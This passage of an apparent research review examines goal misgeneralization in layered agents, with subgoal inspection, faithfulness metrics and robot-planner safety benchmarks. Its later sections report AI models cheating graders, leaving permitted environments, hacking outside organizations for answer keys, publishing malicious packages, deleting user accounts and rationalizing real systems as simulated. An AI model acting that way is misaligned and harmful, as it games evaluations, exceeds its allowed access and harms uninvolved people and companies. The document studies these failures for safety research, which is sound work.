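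3. **Prepare the test levels.** The researchers move the coin well away from the route to the end, and discard any level that an oracle controller with an oracle skill can't solve.
4. **Run four versions of the agent on the same levels.** For each, they count the runs that reach the coin, reach the end without it, or reach neither.

The table shows the predicted results under three explanations, assuming that the frozen skill completes 90% of routes and that accidental contact with the coin is rare.

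| Version of the agent | Controller has learned "go to the end" | Controller makes scattered choices | Controller is right, but the skill drifts to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained controller, frozen skill | End in about 90% of runs | Usually neither | Usually the end |
| Oracle controller, frozen skill | Coin in about 90% | Coin in about 90% | Usually the end |
| Trained controller, oracle skill | End in nearly all runs | Usually neither | Coin in nearly all runs |
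| Controller retrained with coins in random places, frozen skill | Coin in most runs | Depends on what causes the scatter | Usually the end |

The trained controller with the oracle skill gives a different result under each explanation, and the oracle controller with the frozen skill checks the skill separately. The retrained controller tests the condition that Shah and colleagues add. If it reaches the coin, a controller of the same design can recognize the coin and choose suitable targets, so the first controller's failure wasn't due to a limit of its design.

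The original CoinRun results make the first column the most likely outcome, but splitting the agent in two could change what it learns. The original agent had to learn a long series of moves to reach the coin, whereas a controller that chooses positions might easily learn to select the coin's position. It might just as easily learn to request the right-hand edge of the screen every time. If the first version of the agent mostly reached the coin, that would be evidence that a layered design can protect against this proxy.

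The experiment requires a manageable amount of compute. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 GPU-hours to train each agent, so training ten controllers with fixed coins and ten with random ones would take about 600 GPU-hours at the same rate. Training several of each matters because two controllers with the same training data could learn different goals. With 1,000 test levels, the standard error for a rate of 90% would be about one percentage point.

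The researchers could add levels where the route to the end first leads left, to learn whether the controller has a goal or only a habit of requesting positions to the right. They could also place the coin at random in a small, fixed share of the training levels and vary H. Reducing H from 50 steps to 10 would give the controller about five times as many choices per level without changing the share of distinguishing levels, which would directly test premise 2.

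## Reading the subgoals to detect a wrong goal

Oracle substitution requires a correct version of a layer and a second run of the task. An inspector can check a two-layer agent more quickly by reading the subgoals, which all pass through the interface. If the hospital robot's log shows a request for the waiting room, somebody can stop the robot before it arrives.

Reading the subgoals can reveal a wrong goal only under four conditions:

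1. The inspector can tell what each subgoal asks for.
2. The skills act on the subgoals.
3. The subgoals contain enough detail to separate the intended goal from the proxy goal.
4. The inspector knows what the right subgoal would have been.

### Sentences, positions and learned vectors

An inspector can learn more from some kinds of interface than from others. The table shows how the same request might look in three versions of the hospital robot.

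| Interface | Logged subgoal | What the inspector learns | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | "Take the tray to the last room" | What sort of place the controller is requesting | The exact spot, and whether the skill responds to the words in their ordinary sense |
| Target position | 40 m along the corridor, 2 m to the left | Exactly where the robot should go | Whether the controller chose the spot as the station or as the end of the corridor |
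| Learned vector | A list of 64 numbers | Nothing until somebody decodes it | Whatever the decoder leaves out |

In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2019) built an agent whose controller gives its skill written instructions for rearranging coloured objects. They argue that written subgoals make failures easier to recognize and diagnose, but their experiments measured how well the agent learned and generalized, not how well people could diagnose its failures. A written subgoal such as "red ball in front of blue cube" also covers every arrangement that satisfies it, whereas a target state specifies the exact position of every object.

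The wording of a subgoal can also suggest why the controller chose it. "Go to the nurses' station" and "go to the last room" lead to the same place in the training wards, but only the first names the intended goal. The wording is weak evidence if the controller learned its phrases from people. They would have called the last room the nurses' station in every training ward, so a controller with the proxy goal might use that name for whichever room is last.

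When subgoals are learned vectors, people need a decoder to read them. For their analysis of LeWorldModel, Caselli and colleagues trained a small network to turn the controller's subgoals back into images. They used it to examine failures, not to control the agent. Such a decoder will produce an image for any vector, even one that matches no real situation. An inspector can check the image by giving the vector to the skill in a simulator from several starting points and noting where the agent ends up.

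### How the layers can develop a private code

Subgoals written in plain English can lose their usual meaning if both layers train together on a shared reward. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses the simplest case. A controller sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue" to a skill, which reads it and presses a button. Both earn a reward if the skill presses red for a triangle or blue for a square.

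Let x be the probability that the controller sends the message with the right ordinary meaning, and y the probability that the skill presses the button named in the message. Two errors cancel out, so

P(reward) = xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

Let x be the probability that the skill presses the button the message names, and y the probability that the controller names the right button. Training changes x in proportion to y − ½, and y in proportion to x − ½. Jacob and colleagues prove that if x + y starts below 1, the skill ends up always pressing the button the message doesn't name. Suppose x starts at 70% and y at 20%. The agent then earns a reward in 38% of rounds. After training it earns one in every round, but "push red" now makes the skill press blue. An inspector reading the messages would think the controller was always wrong.

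Jacob and colleagues found a milder version of this drift in a strategy game, where a controller wrote commands and a skill moved the units. After joint training, the skill sometimes built spearmen when the controller commanded it to build swordmen, probably because spearmen are slightly stronger. The agent won 65.7% of its games when the skill was paired with the controller it was trained with, but only 48.4% when it was paired with a controller that had only imitated people. Part of that drop may come from the second controller's worse strategy rather than from misread commands.

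Training one skill with three controllers, each playing under different rules, reduced the drift. Paired with the same imitating controller, this skill won 60.7% of games. In the two-button game, a similar method trains the skill with two controllers, the second of which plays with the rewards reversed. This provably prevents drift entirely if the skill starts out following the ordinary meaning more than half the time and the two controllers start out alike. Because the rewards are reversed, the two controllers' pressures on the skill cancel at first, and each controller adapts to what the messages already mean.

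A simpler solution is to stop training the skill before the controller starts learning from rewards. Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues did this in *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023), using a simulated 3D world where the agent must place an object of the right colour on a sensor to open a gate and reach an apple. The researchers recorded pairs of people, one typing instructions and the other carrying them out. They trained a skill to imitate the second person, then froze it. The controller, which issues a command every eight steps, learned partly by imitating the first person and partly from rewards.

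Because the skill no longer changed, the two layers couldn't develop new meanings for the commands. The controller had to use commands that the skill had already learned from people. The researchers found the resulting commands meaningful, and the agent learned hard tasks that a single-layer agent with the same data did not.

Freezing the skill fixes how it responds to a command, but a controller trained on rewards could still exploit an odd response. If "go left" happened to make the skill pick up a key, the controller could learn to write "go left" whenever it needed a key. Training the controller to imitate people discourages this. In these experiments, the agent also needed both imitation and rewards to learn any of the tasks in the time allowed.

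Some readable commands reveal little about the controller's final goal. Ahuja and colleagues found that "Drop it" was more common in the hard tasks and suggest that the controller used it to correct the skill's mistakes. An inspector could easily misread the command as a change of plan.

### Measuring whether the skills use the subgoals

Even a clear subgoal is useless to an inspector if the skill ignores it, as many robot policies ignore their instructions. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured whether the skill ignores its subgoals in a two-layer system adapted from π0.5. The system's controller writes up to seven waypoints at a time, each containing a target position for the arm, an open or closed gripper, and the number of steps to take. The skill turns each waypoint into movements, but it also receives information from the camera images and the written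 instruction, so it can often work out what to do without the waypoint.

The researchers used two measures. Sensitivity, S, shows how much the skill's movements change when only the waypoint changes. The skill generates movements from random noise ε, so they compared the effect of changing the waypoint with the effect of drawing new noise:

S = median ‖π_L(q + δ; ε) − π_L(q; ε)‖ / median ‖π_L(q; ε′) − π_L(q; ε)‖

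Here q is the planned endpoint, δ is the change to it, and ε′ is the new noise. The images, the instruction and the robot's state stay the same. An S of 100% means that changing the waypoint has as much effect as drawing new noise.

Utility, U, is the loss of task success when the endpoints are missing:

U = success rate with the planned endpoints − success rate with the endpoints erased

The researchers erased an endpoint by replacing it with the arm's position at the start of that movement, which amounts to a plan to stay still. Each success rate in the table comes from 500 trials on a set of long simulated tasks.

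| Version of the skill | S for erased endpoints | Success with the plan | Success with endpoints erased | U, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 0.0 |
| Endpoint added to every layer without limits | 348% | 15% | 1% | 14 |
| Repaired | 42.6% | 96.2% | 88.8% | 7.4 |

The original robot succeeded just as often when every endpoint in its plan amounted to "stay where you are", so an inspector reading those endpoints would have learned almost nothing about what made the robot move. But swapping the main camera image changed the skill's movements 2.81 times as much as new noise did, and swapping the instruction changed them 1.58 times as much.

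One attempted repair fed the endpoint into every layer of the skill's network, as the displacement from the arm's current position. This made S very large but ruined the robot's performance. A high S therefore shows that a subgoal influences the skill, but not that the influence is useful. In the training demonstrations, the displacement is roughly the sum of the movements the skill has to predict, so the network can fit the demonstrations by spreading the displacement over the available steps, without using the images. Its response to a changed image fell to 27% of the original level, and every failure was a timeout.

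The successful repair, normalized goal modulation, limits this shortcut in three ways. The skill generates a movement by gradually removing noise, and the extra signal enters only during the early stages, which determine the movement's rough shape. During training, the researchers added random errors to the endpoints, so that the skill had to check them against the images, and replaced the endpoint with a blank in 15% of cases. The repaired skill kept 82% of its original response to images, and erasing the endpoints now reduced success by 7.4 points, or 37 trials out of 500.

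The endpoints improved performance, but the robot still succeeded in 88.8% of trials without them, so most of its successes didn't depend on them. Xie and colleagues trained each version only once and tested only one architecture, so the size of the effect may vary. Erasing an endpoint also doesn't show what the skill would do with a wrong one. To find out, researchers could replace the endpoint with the position of a different object and see which object the arm reaches, as in a test for neutrality.

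Subgoals written as sentences can have the same weakness. *π0.5* (2025), which introduced the original model, compares ways of choosing the subtask sentence that normally guides the robot's movements. The complete system did best. The second-best version was trained on subtask sentences but wrote none while working, and a version trained without them did much worse. Much of the benefit of the sentences therefore came from learning to predict them, and someone who reads them sees only part of what controls the robot.

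### When the plan and the actions disagree

If the skills don't reliably follow the subgoals, designers can add a check that they do. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a robot model that writes a plan and then generates movements to carry it out. On familiar tasks, the written plans were correct every time, and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the plan named the soup but the robot grasped the cream cheese.

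Their method generates ten possible series of movements for each step of the plan and simulates the outcomes. A vision-language model compares each final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first series whose image matches. With unfamiliar backgrounds and camera angles, the robot succeeded 45% of the time, over 17 percentage points more than the next-best method. The experiments took place in simulation, where predicting an outcome is easy. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed virtual copy of them.

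This check makes the log a better guide to what the robot will do, but it doesn't protect against a wrong plan. If the hospital robot's plan were to go to the waiting room, Wu and colleagues' method would select the movements most likely to get it there.

Agreement between text and movement also doesn't prove that the text caused the movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) examines driving models that describe the scene, justify a decision, name a manoeuvre and then plan a path. It checks five links in this chain, such as whether the path fits the justification. In about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a model trained only on demonstrations got all five links right 27.7% of the time. Also rewarding consistency during training raised this to 61.4%.

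They show that if the text determines the path, the two must be consistent, but consistency alone doesn't prove that it does. A model could compute the path directly from the images and produce a matching explanation alongside it. The decisive test is to overwrite the text, for example by changing "keep lane" to "turn right", and see whether the path changes. They consider such interventions generally impractical as a training objective, but an inspector would need only a limited number to test an interface. The interventions are straightforward in a two-layer agent because the subgoal is a separate input to the skill.

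### Detail and knowledge of the right answer

Ahuja and colleagues call language a "lossy channel" because a sentence omits much of what happens. In their tasks, for example, a controller that matches the key to the sensor and one that always takes the nearest key could both issue the subgoal "pick up the key". "Pick up the blue key" is more informative, but only to an inspector who knows the colour of the sensor.

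An inspector may be unable to detect a wrong goal from a single subgoal, even a precise one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found it hard to define the proxy goal exactly in their key-and-chest mazes, so they measured the average number of keys the agent carried. In a two-layer version with three chests within reach, the first three requests to fetch a key would look harmless, and an inspector would suspect the fourth only if they had counted both keys and chests.

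An expert's choice isn't always a reliable standard either. In the *π0.5* experiments, the robot did better when the model chose its own subtasks than when a human expert chose them. So if an inspector disagrees with a controller, the inspector may be wrong.

### How quickly the evidence builds up

Suppose the hospital robot's log meets all four conditions. The inspector still has to weigh each suspicious subgoal against the possibility of an ordinary mistake. Bayes' rule gives

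odds of a proxy goal after = odds before × P(subgoal | proxy goal) / P(subgoal | intended goal)

Suppose that, in wards with the station halfway along the corridor, a controller with the proxy goal requests the end of the corridor 90% of the time, and one with the intended goal does so by mistake 10% of the time. Each request for the end is nine times as likely under the proxy goal. If the inspector initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the controller has the proxy goal, the odds start at 1 to 99 and rise with each such request as follows.

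| Requests for the end of the corridor | Probability of the proxy goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 99% |

Counting controllers gives the same result. Of 1,000 controllers, 10 have the proxy goal, and about 7 of those would request the end three times in a row. Of the other 990, only about 1 would do so by chance. A request for the station would cancel out one request for the end.

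The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. If a smudged label makes the controller misread one ward's map, all its requests in that ward may be wrong for the same reason. Three such requests could provide little more evidence than one, which would leave the probability near 8%. The inspector should therefore look for the same mistake in several wards.

In a ward like those used in training, both controllers request the end of the corridor equally often. The ratio is 1, so the probability stays at 1% even after a million deliveries. If one delivery in 1,000 goes to a ward with the station elsewhere, the inspector will wait an average of 3,000 deliveries to see three informative requests. Unless somebody intervenes, a robot with the proxy goal will probably take the medicines to the wrong room on each of those three deliveries.

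### Querying the controller about invented situations

An inspector can create distinguishing situations instead of waiting for them to occur. The controller takes an observation φ(s) and returns a subgoal z, so the inspector can give it the map of an invented ward and record the subgoal without passing it to a skill. The robot doesn't move, so the test can't send medicines to the wrong place. The faster of the planners that Xie and colleagues tested took 125 milliseconds to produce a plan on a real robot. At that speed, 1,000 queries would take about two minutes.

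The same method is less convenient with a single network that turns observations directly into motor commands. The routes to the halfway room and the end of the corridor start the same way, so the first command would probably be the same for both goals. The engineer would have to simulate the robot's movements until the routes separated, whereas one query is enough if a controller outputs its destination.

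Choosing the right queries requires thinking about possible proxies. If the station was the last and largest room in every training ward, the controller might have learned to go to the station, the last room or the largest room.

| Invented ward | Goal is the station | Goal is the last room | Goal is the largest room |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last room is the station and the largest room | Last room | Last room | Last room |
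| The station is halfway along, and the last room is the largest | Halfway room | Last room | Last room |
| The station is halfway along and is the largest room | Halfway room | Last room | Halfway room |
| The station is halfway along, and the largest room is by the lift | Halfway room | Last room | Room by the lift |

Only the last ward separates all three goals in a single query. An engineer who can't list the likely proxies could change one feature of the map at a time and see which changes affect the controller's choice.

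No query can distinguish the goals if the controller's map doesn't label the station, because both layouts then give it the same input. When the controller has a memory, each invented observation also needs a plausible history.

Camera images are harder to invent than maps. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add dangers, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist, to 66 driving scenes. They counted how often the written reasoning and the planned path both responded appropriately and the response was attributed to the danger. This happened in 7.6% of scenes (about five) for the model they had trained for consistency, and in 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo-1.5, an existing driving model.

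In one scene with an added cyclist, a model wrote that it should slow down but planned a path that sped up. Inspectors should therefore record both the text and the planned movement when a system produces both. The researchers treat the results only as a rough indication of robustness. None of the models had trained on generated images, so their low scores don't show that they had wrong goals. A controller that works from a list of objects largely avoids this problem, because an invented list has the same format as a real one, though an unusual combination of objects may still confuse it.

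If the controller is simple enough, an inspector can read its decision rule instead of only its outputs. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a grid game in which the target was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The policy was a small decision tree, and reading it was enough to see that the agent hadn't learned the actual task. When the target and lava were moved in later tests, the agent got stuck. This is closer to a capability failure than to competent pursuit of a proxy, and the agent had no separate skills. Still, reading the tree exposed the fault before anyone had built a level where the learned rule and the intended task would lead to different behavior. Watching the agent in its training levels could not have exposed it.

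### Evaluators that reject unreachable targets

Designers can also automate part of the inspection. Mingde Zhao's thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, adds an evaluator to agents that generate their own targets. The evaluator estimates D(s, g), the number of steps that the agent will need to get from state s to target g. After each step, from s to s′, it updates its estimate by the rule

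D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

D is 0 once the agent has reached the target and infinite if the episode ends first. The evaluator keeps a separate probability for each number of steps, so the chance of reaching the target within τ steps is

P(D ≤ τ) = Σ_{t=1}^{τ} P(D = t)

If this chance is close to zero, the agent rejects the target and can generate another.

In one of the thesis's test games, the agent must find a sword and a shield and then defeat a monster. Some generated targets can never occur, such as a picture of the game with no agent in it. Others are possible in general but not from the agent's current state. For example, the agent can't drop the sword once it has picked it up, so it can't return to a state where it doesn't have the sword. In the experiments with an agent called Skipper, about 3% of the generated targets could never occur, and about 5% were out of reach from its current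 state.

An evaluator that learns only from targets the agent has reached gets no examples of impossible ones. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, warns that such an evaluator may still wrongly favour impossible targets. The solution is to add the generator's proposals and targets from other episodes to the training data. With an evaluator trained on this data, Skipper chose impossible targets much less often and performed better in unfamiliar levels.

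The evaluator accepts the waiting room because its P(D ≤ τ) is close to 1. More training would only make this estimate more accurate, because the update rule does not depend on whether the medicines belong there.

The thesis also defines a target's quality as the reward collected on the way plus the discounted value of the state where the agent ends up. An evaluator using this definition could reject the waiting room if its value estimates were correct. But if it learned them in the original wards, it could easily assign a high value to the end of the corridor, as the CoinRun agent's critic did to the end of the level. To learn otherwise, it would need examples from wards where the station is somewhere else, and the controller could have learned the right goal from the same examples.

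## Language-model planners that direct robot and software skills

When a language model directs a robot, it acts as a controller whose subgoals are calls to named skills. Many such systems filter the calls for feasibility, but the filter, like the evaluator that accepted the waiting room, doesn't check whether a call serves the intended goal. One round of planning usually goes like this:

1. The designers give the model a list of skills, such as MOVE_TO and PLACE_ON, with the conditions each one requires and the changes it makes.
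2. The model reads the task and a description of the scene.
3. It proposes a skill call, such as PLACE_ON(knife, table), or a whole sequence of calls.
4. A feasibility check removes calls that the robot couldn't carry out at that point.
5. The skills execute the remaining calls. In some systems the model then sees the result and plans again.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) mentions two forms of the fourth step. One system, SayCan, uses learned estimates of whether each skill would succeed. Another, ProgPrompt, checks written preconditions, which might include that a drawer is open before the robot puts something in it.

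Suppose the hospital robot scores each destination by multiplying the language model's preference for it by the chance of getting there. If the model's preference is 0.8 for the waiting room and 0.2 for the station, and the robot reaches either one 95% of the time, the scores are 0.76 and 0.19. Including the chance of getting there lowers both scores in the same proportion, so the robot still goes to the waiting room.

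### A knife near a child

Zhang and colleagues built DESPITE, a benchmark that tests whether plans are safe as well as feasible. In one task, a person asks the robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. The table compares three plans, the last of which fails because the drawer is closed.

| Plan | Every step is possible | The robot puts the knife down | The child can reach the knife |
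|---|---|---|---|
| Put the knife on the table | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open the drawer, put the knife in, close the drawer | Yes | Yes | No |
| Put the knife in the closed drawer | No | No | |

A feasibility check rejects only the third plan. To detect the danger in the first, DESPITE attaches a danger condition c_a to certain actions. A program follows the plan step by step and keeps a count d, which starts at 0:

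d_i = d_{i−1} + δ_a if c_a is true just before step i, and d_i = d_{i−1} otherwise

Here a is the action at step i and δ_a is the amount it adds. A plan is safe if every step is possible, the last step reaches the goal and d is still 0. For PLACE_ON(knife, table), the danger condition is that a child is near the table. The planner's input includes a scene description that mentions the child, but not the danger rule. Because the verdict follows from logic, the same plan always gets the same result, which isn't guaranteed when a second language model judges the plan.

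DESPITE contains 12,279 tasks. A language model generated 33,728 candidates from collections of household tasks, a database of social norms and US hospital records of injuries. Automated checks removed 46% of them, partly by requiring that a conventional planning program could find both a safe and a dangerous plan for each task, and human reviewers rejected about a third of the rest. The dangers include burns and collisions, as well as invasions of privacy and breaches of social norms, which the researchers call normative dangers.

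### Better planning without much more caution

Zhang and colleagues tested 23 models in November 2025, using 1,044 tasks that a panel of seven models had found difficult. DESPITE has no physical robot, and an action always works when its preconditions hold, so every failure is due to the planner rather than the skills. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Valid plans | Valid and safe | Valid but dangerous | Avoided danger, whether or not the plan was valid |
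|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.0% | 18.5% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.3% | 28.3% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.3% | 43.0% | 56.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 51.4% | 19.0% | 32.4% | 46.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 44.8% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 52.5% | 21.6% | 30.9% | 52.0% |
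| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 41.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro Preview was the best planner, failing to produce a valid plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. A designer who compared only the rates of failure to produce a valid plan would rank it level with GPT-5 and DeepSeek's reasoning model, even though their plans were dangerous in 18.5% and 43.0% of tasks.

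The last column shows safety awareness. For invalid plans, the validator changes the scene before each step so that the action's preconditions hold, then counts the dangers as usual. Among the 18 open models, which have 3 to 671 billion parameters, the share of valid plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while safety awareness stayed between 38% and 57%. On average, a model with ten times as many parameters scored 26.8 percentage points higher on valid plans but only 4.5 points higher on safety awareness.

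The smallest models' scores may be too high. An empty plan triggers no danger and so counts as avoiding it, which means a model that can barely plan could score fairly well by accident. The researchers compared the scores of 50 plans with human judgements of whether the model had tried to avoid the danger, and the two always agreed. But if some of the small models' caution is accidental, real safety awareness rises faster with model size than the scores do.

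The share of tasks that a model completed safely was close to the product of the two abilities:

valid and safe ≈ valid plans × safety awareness

For GPT-5 this gives 0.995 × 0.814, or 81.0%, which matches the actual result. The approximation is worse for middling planners, predicting 27% for the largest Llama model, which achieved 21.6%, and 24% for DeepSeek without reasoning, which achieved 19.0%. One likely reason is that the safe plan typically needs an extra step, such as opening the drawer, which gives a middling planner another chance to make a mistake.

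Turning on DeepSeek's reasoning nearly tripled its safe plans but also raised its dangerous ones from 32.4% to 43.0%, much as more reliable skills increased both kinds of delivery in the hospital. In DESPITE, the controller itself got better at putting steps together, so greater competence can increase both safe and dangerous plans even within one layer.

Three proprietary reasoning models scored much higher on safety awareness, with GPT-5 at 81%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 74% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 72%. Neither reasoning nor proprietary training can fully explain the difference, because DeepSeek's reasoning model scored only 57%, and the proprietary models GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55% and 50%. Zhang and colleagues suspect a combination of the two, but three models are too few to establish that, and the developers disclose little about their training.

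Even GPT-5 produced a safe plan much less often for tasks with normative dangers (63.5%) than for those with physical ones (86.9%). In one normative task, a delivery robot can interrupt a church service to hand over its parcel or wait until the service ends. The researchers point out that a spill or a collision changes the scene in a way a sensor could detect, whereas a breach of etiquette causes no comparable change.

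### What models know and what they plan

A planner that leaves a knife beside a child might fail to recognize the danger, or might recognize it but not account for it when planning. Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) tested these two possibilities separately in *CAPSafe*. They first asked nine models whether single actions, such as wiping a stove burner that might be hot, were safe. They then asked the models to plan 243 household tasks, all of which could be done safely, in scenes with an average of 96 objects and 12 possible hazards.

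They also varied the safety information in the prompts. Some prompts included written guidelines summarizing the benchmark's hazards, and some included example plans that avoided hazards. The table gives the results for three of the models.

| Model | Unsafe actions recognized | Safe and successful plans, no safety information | With guidelines | With safe examples | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
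| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 35.8% | 67.5% | 58.0% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 44.9% | 48.6% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 30.9% | 31.3% |

Gemini recognized nearly every unsafe action when asked directly, but it also rejected 22.7% of the safe ones, so general caution accounts for some of its score. When it planned without safety information, it completed 93.4% of the tasks but only 35.8% safely. The guidelines nearly doubled the safe completion rate and barely changed the overall rate. Much of Gemini's problem was therefore that nothing in the original request prompted it to use its ability to recognize unsafe actions. Qwen3-32B scored nearly as well on the direct questions, but the guidelines hardly helped it, probably because it struggled to plan the tasks at all.

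*CAPSafe*'s definition of a hazard also includes what the robot leaves behind, such as open cupboards and running taps. Gemini did best when it had reviewed its own plan for hazards. In that condition, 78.2% of its plans were safe and successful, and most of its remaining unsafe tasks involved hazards of this kind. Somebody who asks for a heated slice of potato may well want the cupboard closed afterwards, but that isn't part of the request.

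*SafeMind* (2025) gives further evidence that stating a requirement helps. Each of its 5,558 samples pairs an instruction with an image. A program discards any plan that uses an action outside the robot's skill set, and a language model then judges whether the remaining plans are safe. GPT-4o, an older model, avoided danger in 10.3% of tasks where the instruction itself was hazardous, such as pouring hot water near a dog, and in 19.1% where the hazard was visible only in the image. It complied in 89.7% of tasks where the instruction stated the safety requirement. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

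*SafeMind* also describes an agent that retrieves written safety rules and checks the task, the plan and the individual actions against them. With GPT-4o as its language model, the agent was safe in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.4% for the best of five existing designs. It completed about as many tasks as the most successful of those designs. Its rules came from 300 tasks in the same benchmark, which probably helped, but the result still shows that designers can have an agent check whether a plan is acceptable as well as whether it is possible.

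None of the three benchmarks covers the leading models of late 2026, which may well do better.

### Ignorance, an unclear task or a wrong goal

A dangerous plan in these tests could result from goal misgeneralization if the planner has learned the proxy goal "complete the stated task". That proxy would match the intended goal whenever the obvious plan was also safe. The other explanations are simpler, and three tests would help tell the explanations apart.

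| Explanation | The model is asked whether the action is dangerous | The model is told to avoid the danger | The model is told to avoid it, and there is no safe way to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't recognize the danger | Often answers wrongly | Avoids it if the instruction names it | Stops if the instruction names it |
| The task left out a requirement | Answers correctly | Avoids it | Stops |
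| It loses track in long plans | Answers correctly | Avoids it in short plans | Stops in short tasks |
| It has the proxy goal | Answers correctly | Avoids it if the task still gets done | Completes the task dangerously |

Only the last test distinguishes a planner with a proxy goal from one given an unclear task. DESPITE and *CAPSafe* can't be used for this test because all their tasks have a safe solution, so a planner never has to choose between finishing the task and staying safe.

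The existing results favour the simpler explanations. Gemini improved when given guidelines, as would be expected if the task had been unclear, and Qwen's difficulties are consistent with a lack of planning ability. DESPITE gives no direct evidence about ignorance, since it doesn't test separately whether the models know an action is dangerous. To show goal misgeneralization, researchers would also need to know whether finishing the task and avoiding harm had nearly always coincided in the planner's training. Developers don't publish enough about training for outsiders to check this.

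### One model that plans and acts

A software agent's skills are operations such as running a program, editing a file or opening a web page. The same language model usually chooses each step and writes the command for it, so the layers are less distinct than in a robot. The model's written reasoning reveals some of its plan, but there is no separate controller to replace with an oracle. Evidence from these agents therefore concerns wrong goals in a single model, though some of it comes closer to the last test in the table than anything in the robot benchmarks.

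In August 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that they had deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 sets of graded tasks with known faults that let a model earn a high score by cheating. The trained model then cheated in new situations. In simulated security tests, it left its permitted environment and attacked other organizations' systems to obtain an answer key, sometimes after describing those systems as real. The starting version never did this. When there was no apparent grader and misconduct wouldn't have earned a high score, the trained model behaved normally, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research.

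The faulty tasks rewarded cheating, so the problem started with a wrong reward, as it did for the boat in CoastRunners. But the tasks didn't teach the model to attack outside organizations. That behavior depended on how its training generalized. The results also show that a distinguishing situation for this model has to include a grader, because testing it only in ordinary conversations would have revealed nothing wrong.

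A real incident had some of the same features. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent became, in the company's word, "hyperfocused" on maximizing its score in a test of hacking ability. The agent worked out that another company, Hugging Face, hosted the answers, then broke into its systems to get them. Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the incident. The model trained on faulty tasks attacked the simulated company in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. This result makes rewarded cheating a plausible cause of such incidents, but it can't establish what caused the one at OpenAI.

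An agent that cheats may have learned a few tricks, or it may be trying to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, developed a way to measure the second tendency. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a certain feature f, for example a particular coding style, and that the developer's leadership prefers the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. They then measured

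grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers it − rate of f when the leadership prefers it

If the first copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model that believed everybody liked the style would also use it more often.

The researchers applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between authorities other than the grader changed much less. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

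The robot benchmarks lack this kind of evidence, which comes from making task completion conflict with another requirement and changing only the model's beliefs about which one earns reward. A similar experiment on planners could train one copy of a model to believe that graders reward finishing regardless of the consequences, and another to believe that they reward stopping when a task becomes dangerous. If the first copy left far more knives within reach of children, ignorance of the danger couldn't explain the difference.

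### Real systems mistaken for an exercise

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. The models had their usual safety training but, as Anthropic noted in its first report in July, ran without the classifiers and monitoring that accompany released versions.

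The incidents went differently:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted at least one account.
- An internal research model lost access to its target, broke into an unrelated organization's system, and stopped when it recognized a real company's name.
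- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it eventually broke into another organization's machine.

Anthropic initially regarded the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning often described the internet as simulated. It later concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When separate copies of Mythos 5 reviewed the evidence from its incident one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly described incoming evidence that way in only 1% of its actions.

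The researchers tested what the behavior depended on by returning to chosen points in the records, changing some of the text and letting the models continue. The results were clearest for Opus 4.7.

| Change to the record | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| More evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access wasn't permitted | 23%, nearly all of them only reading data |
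| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

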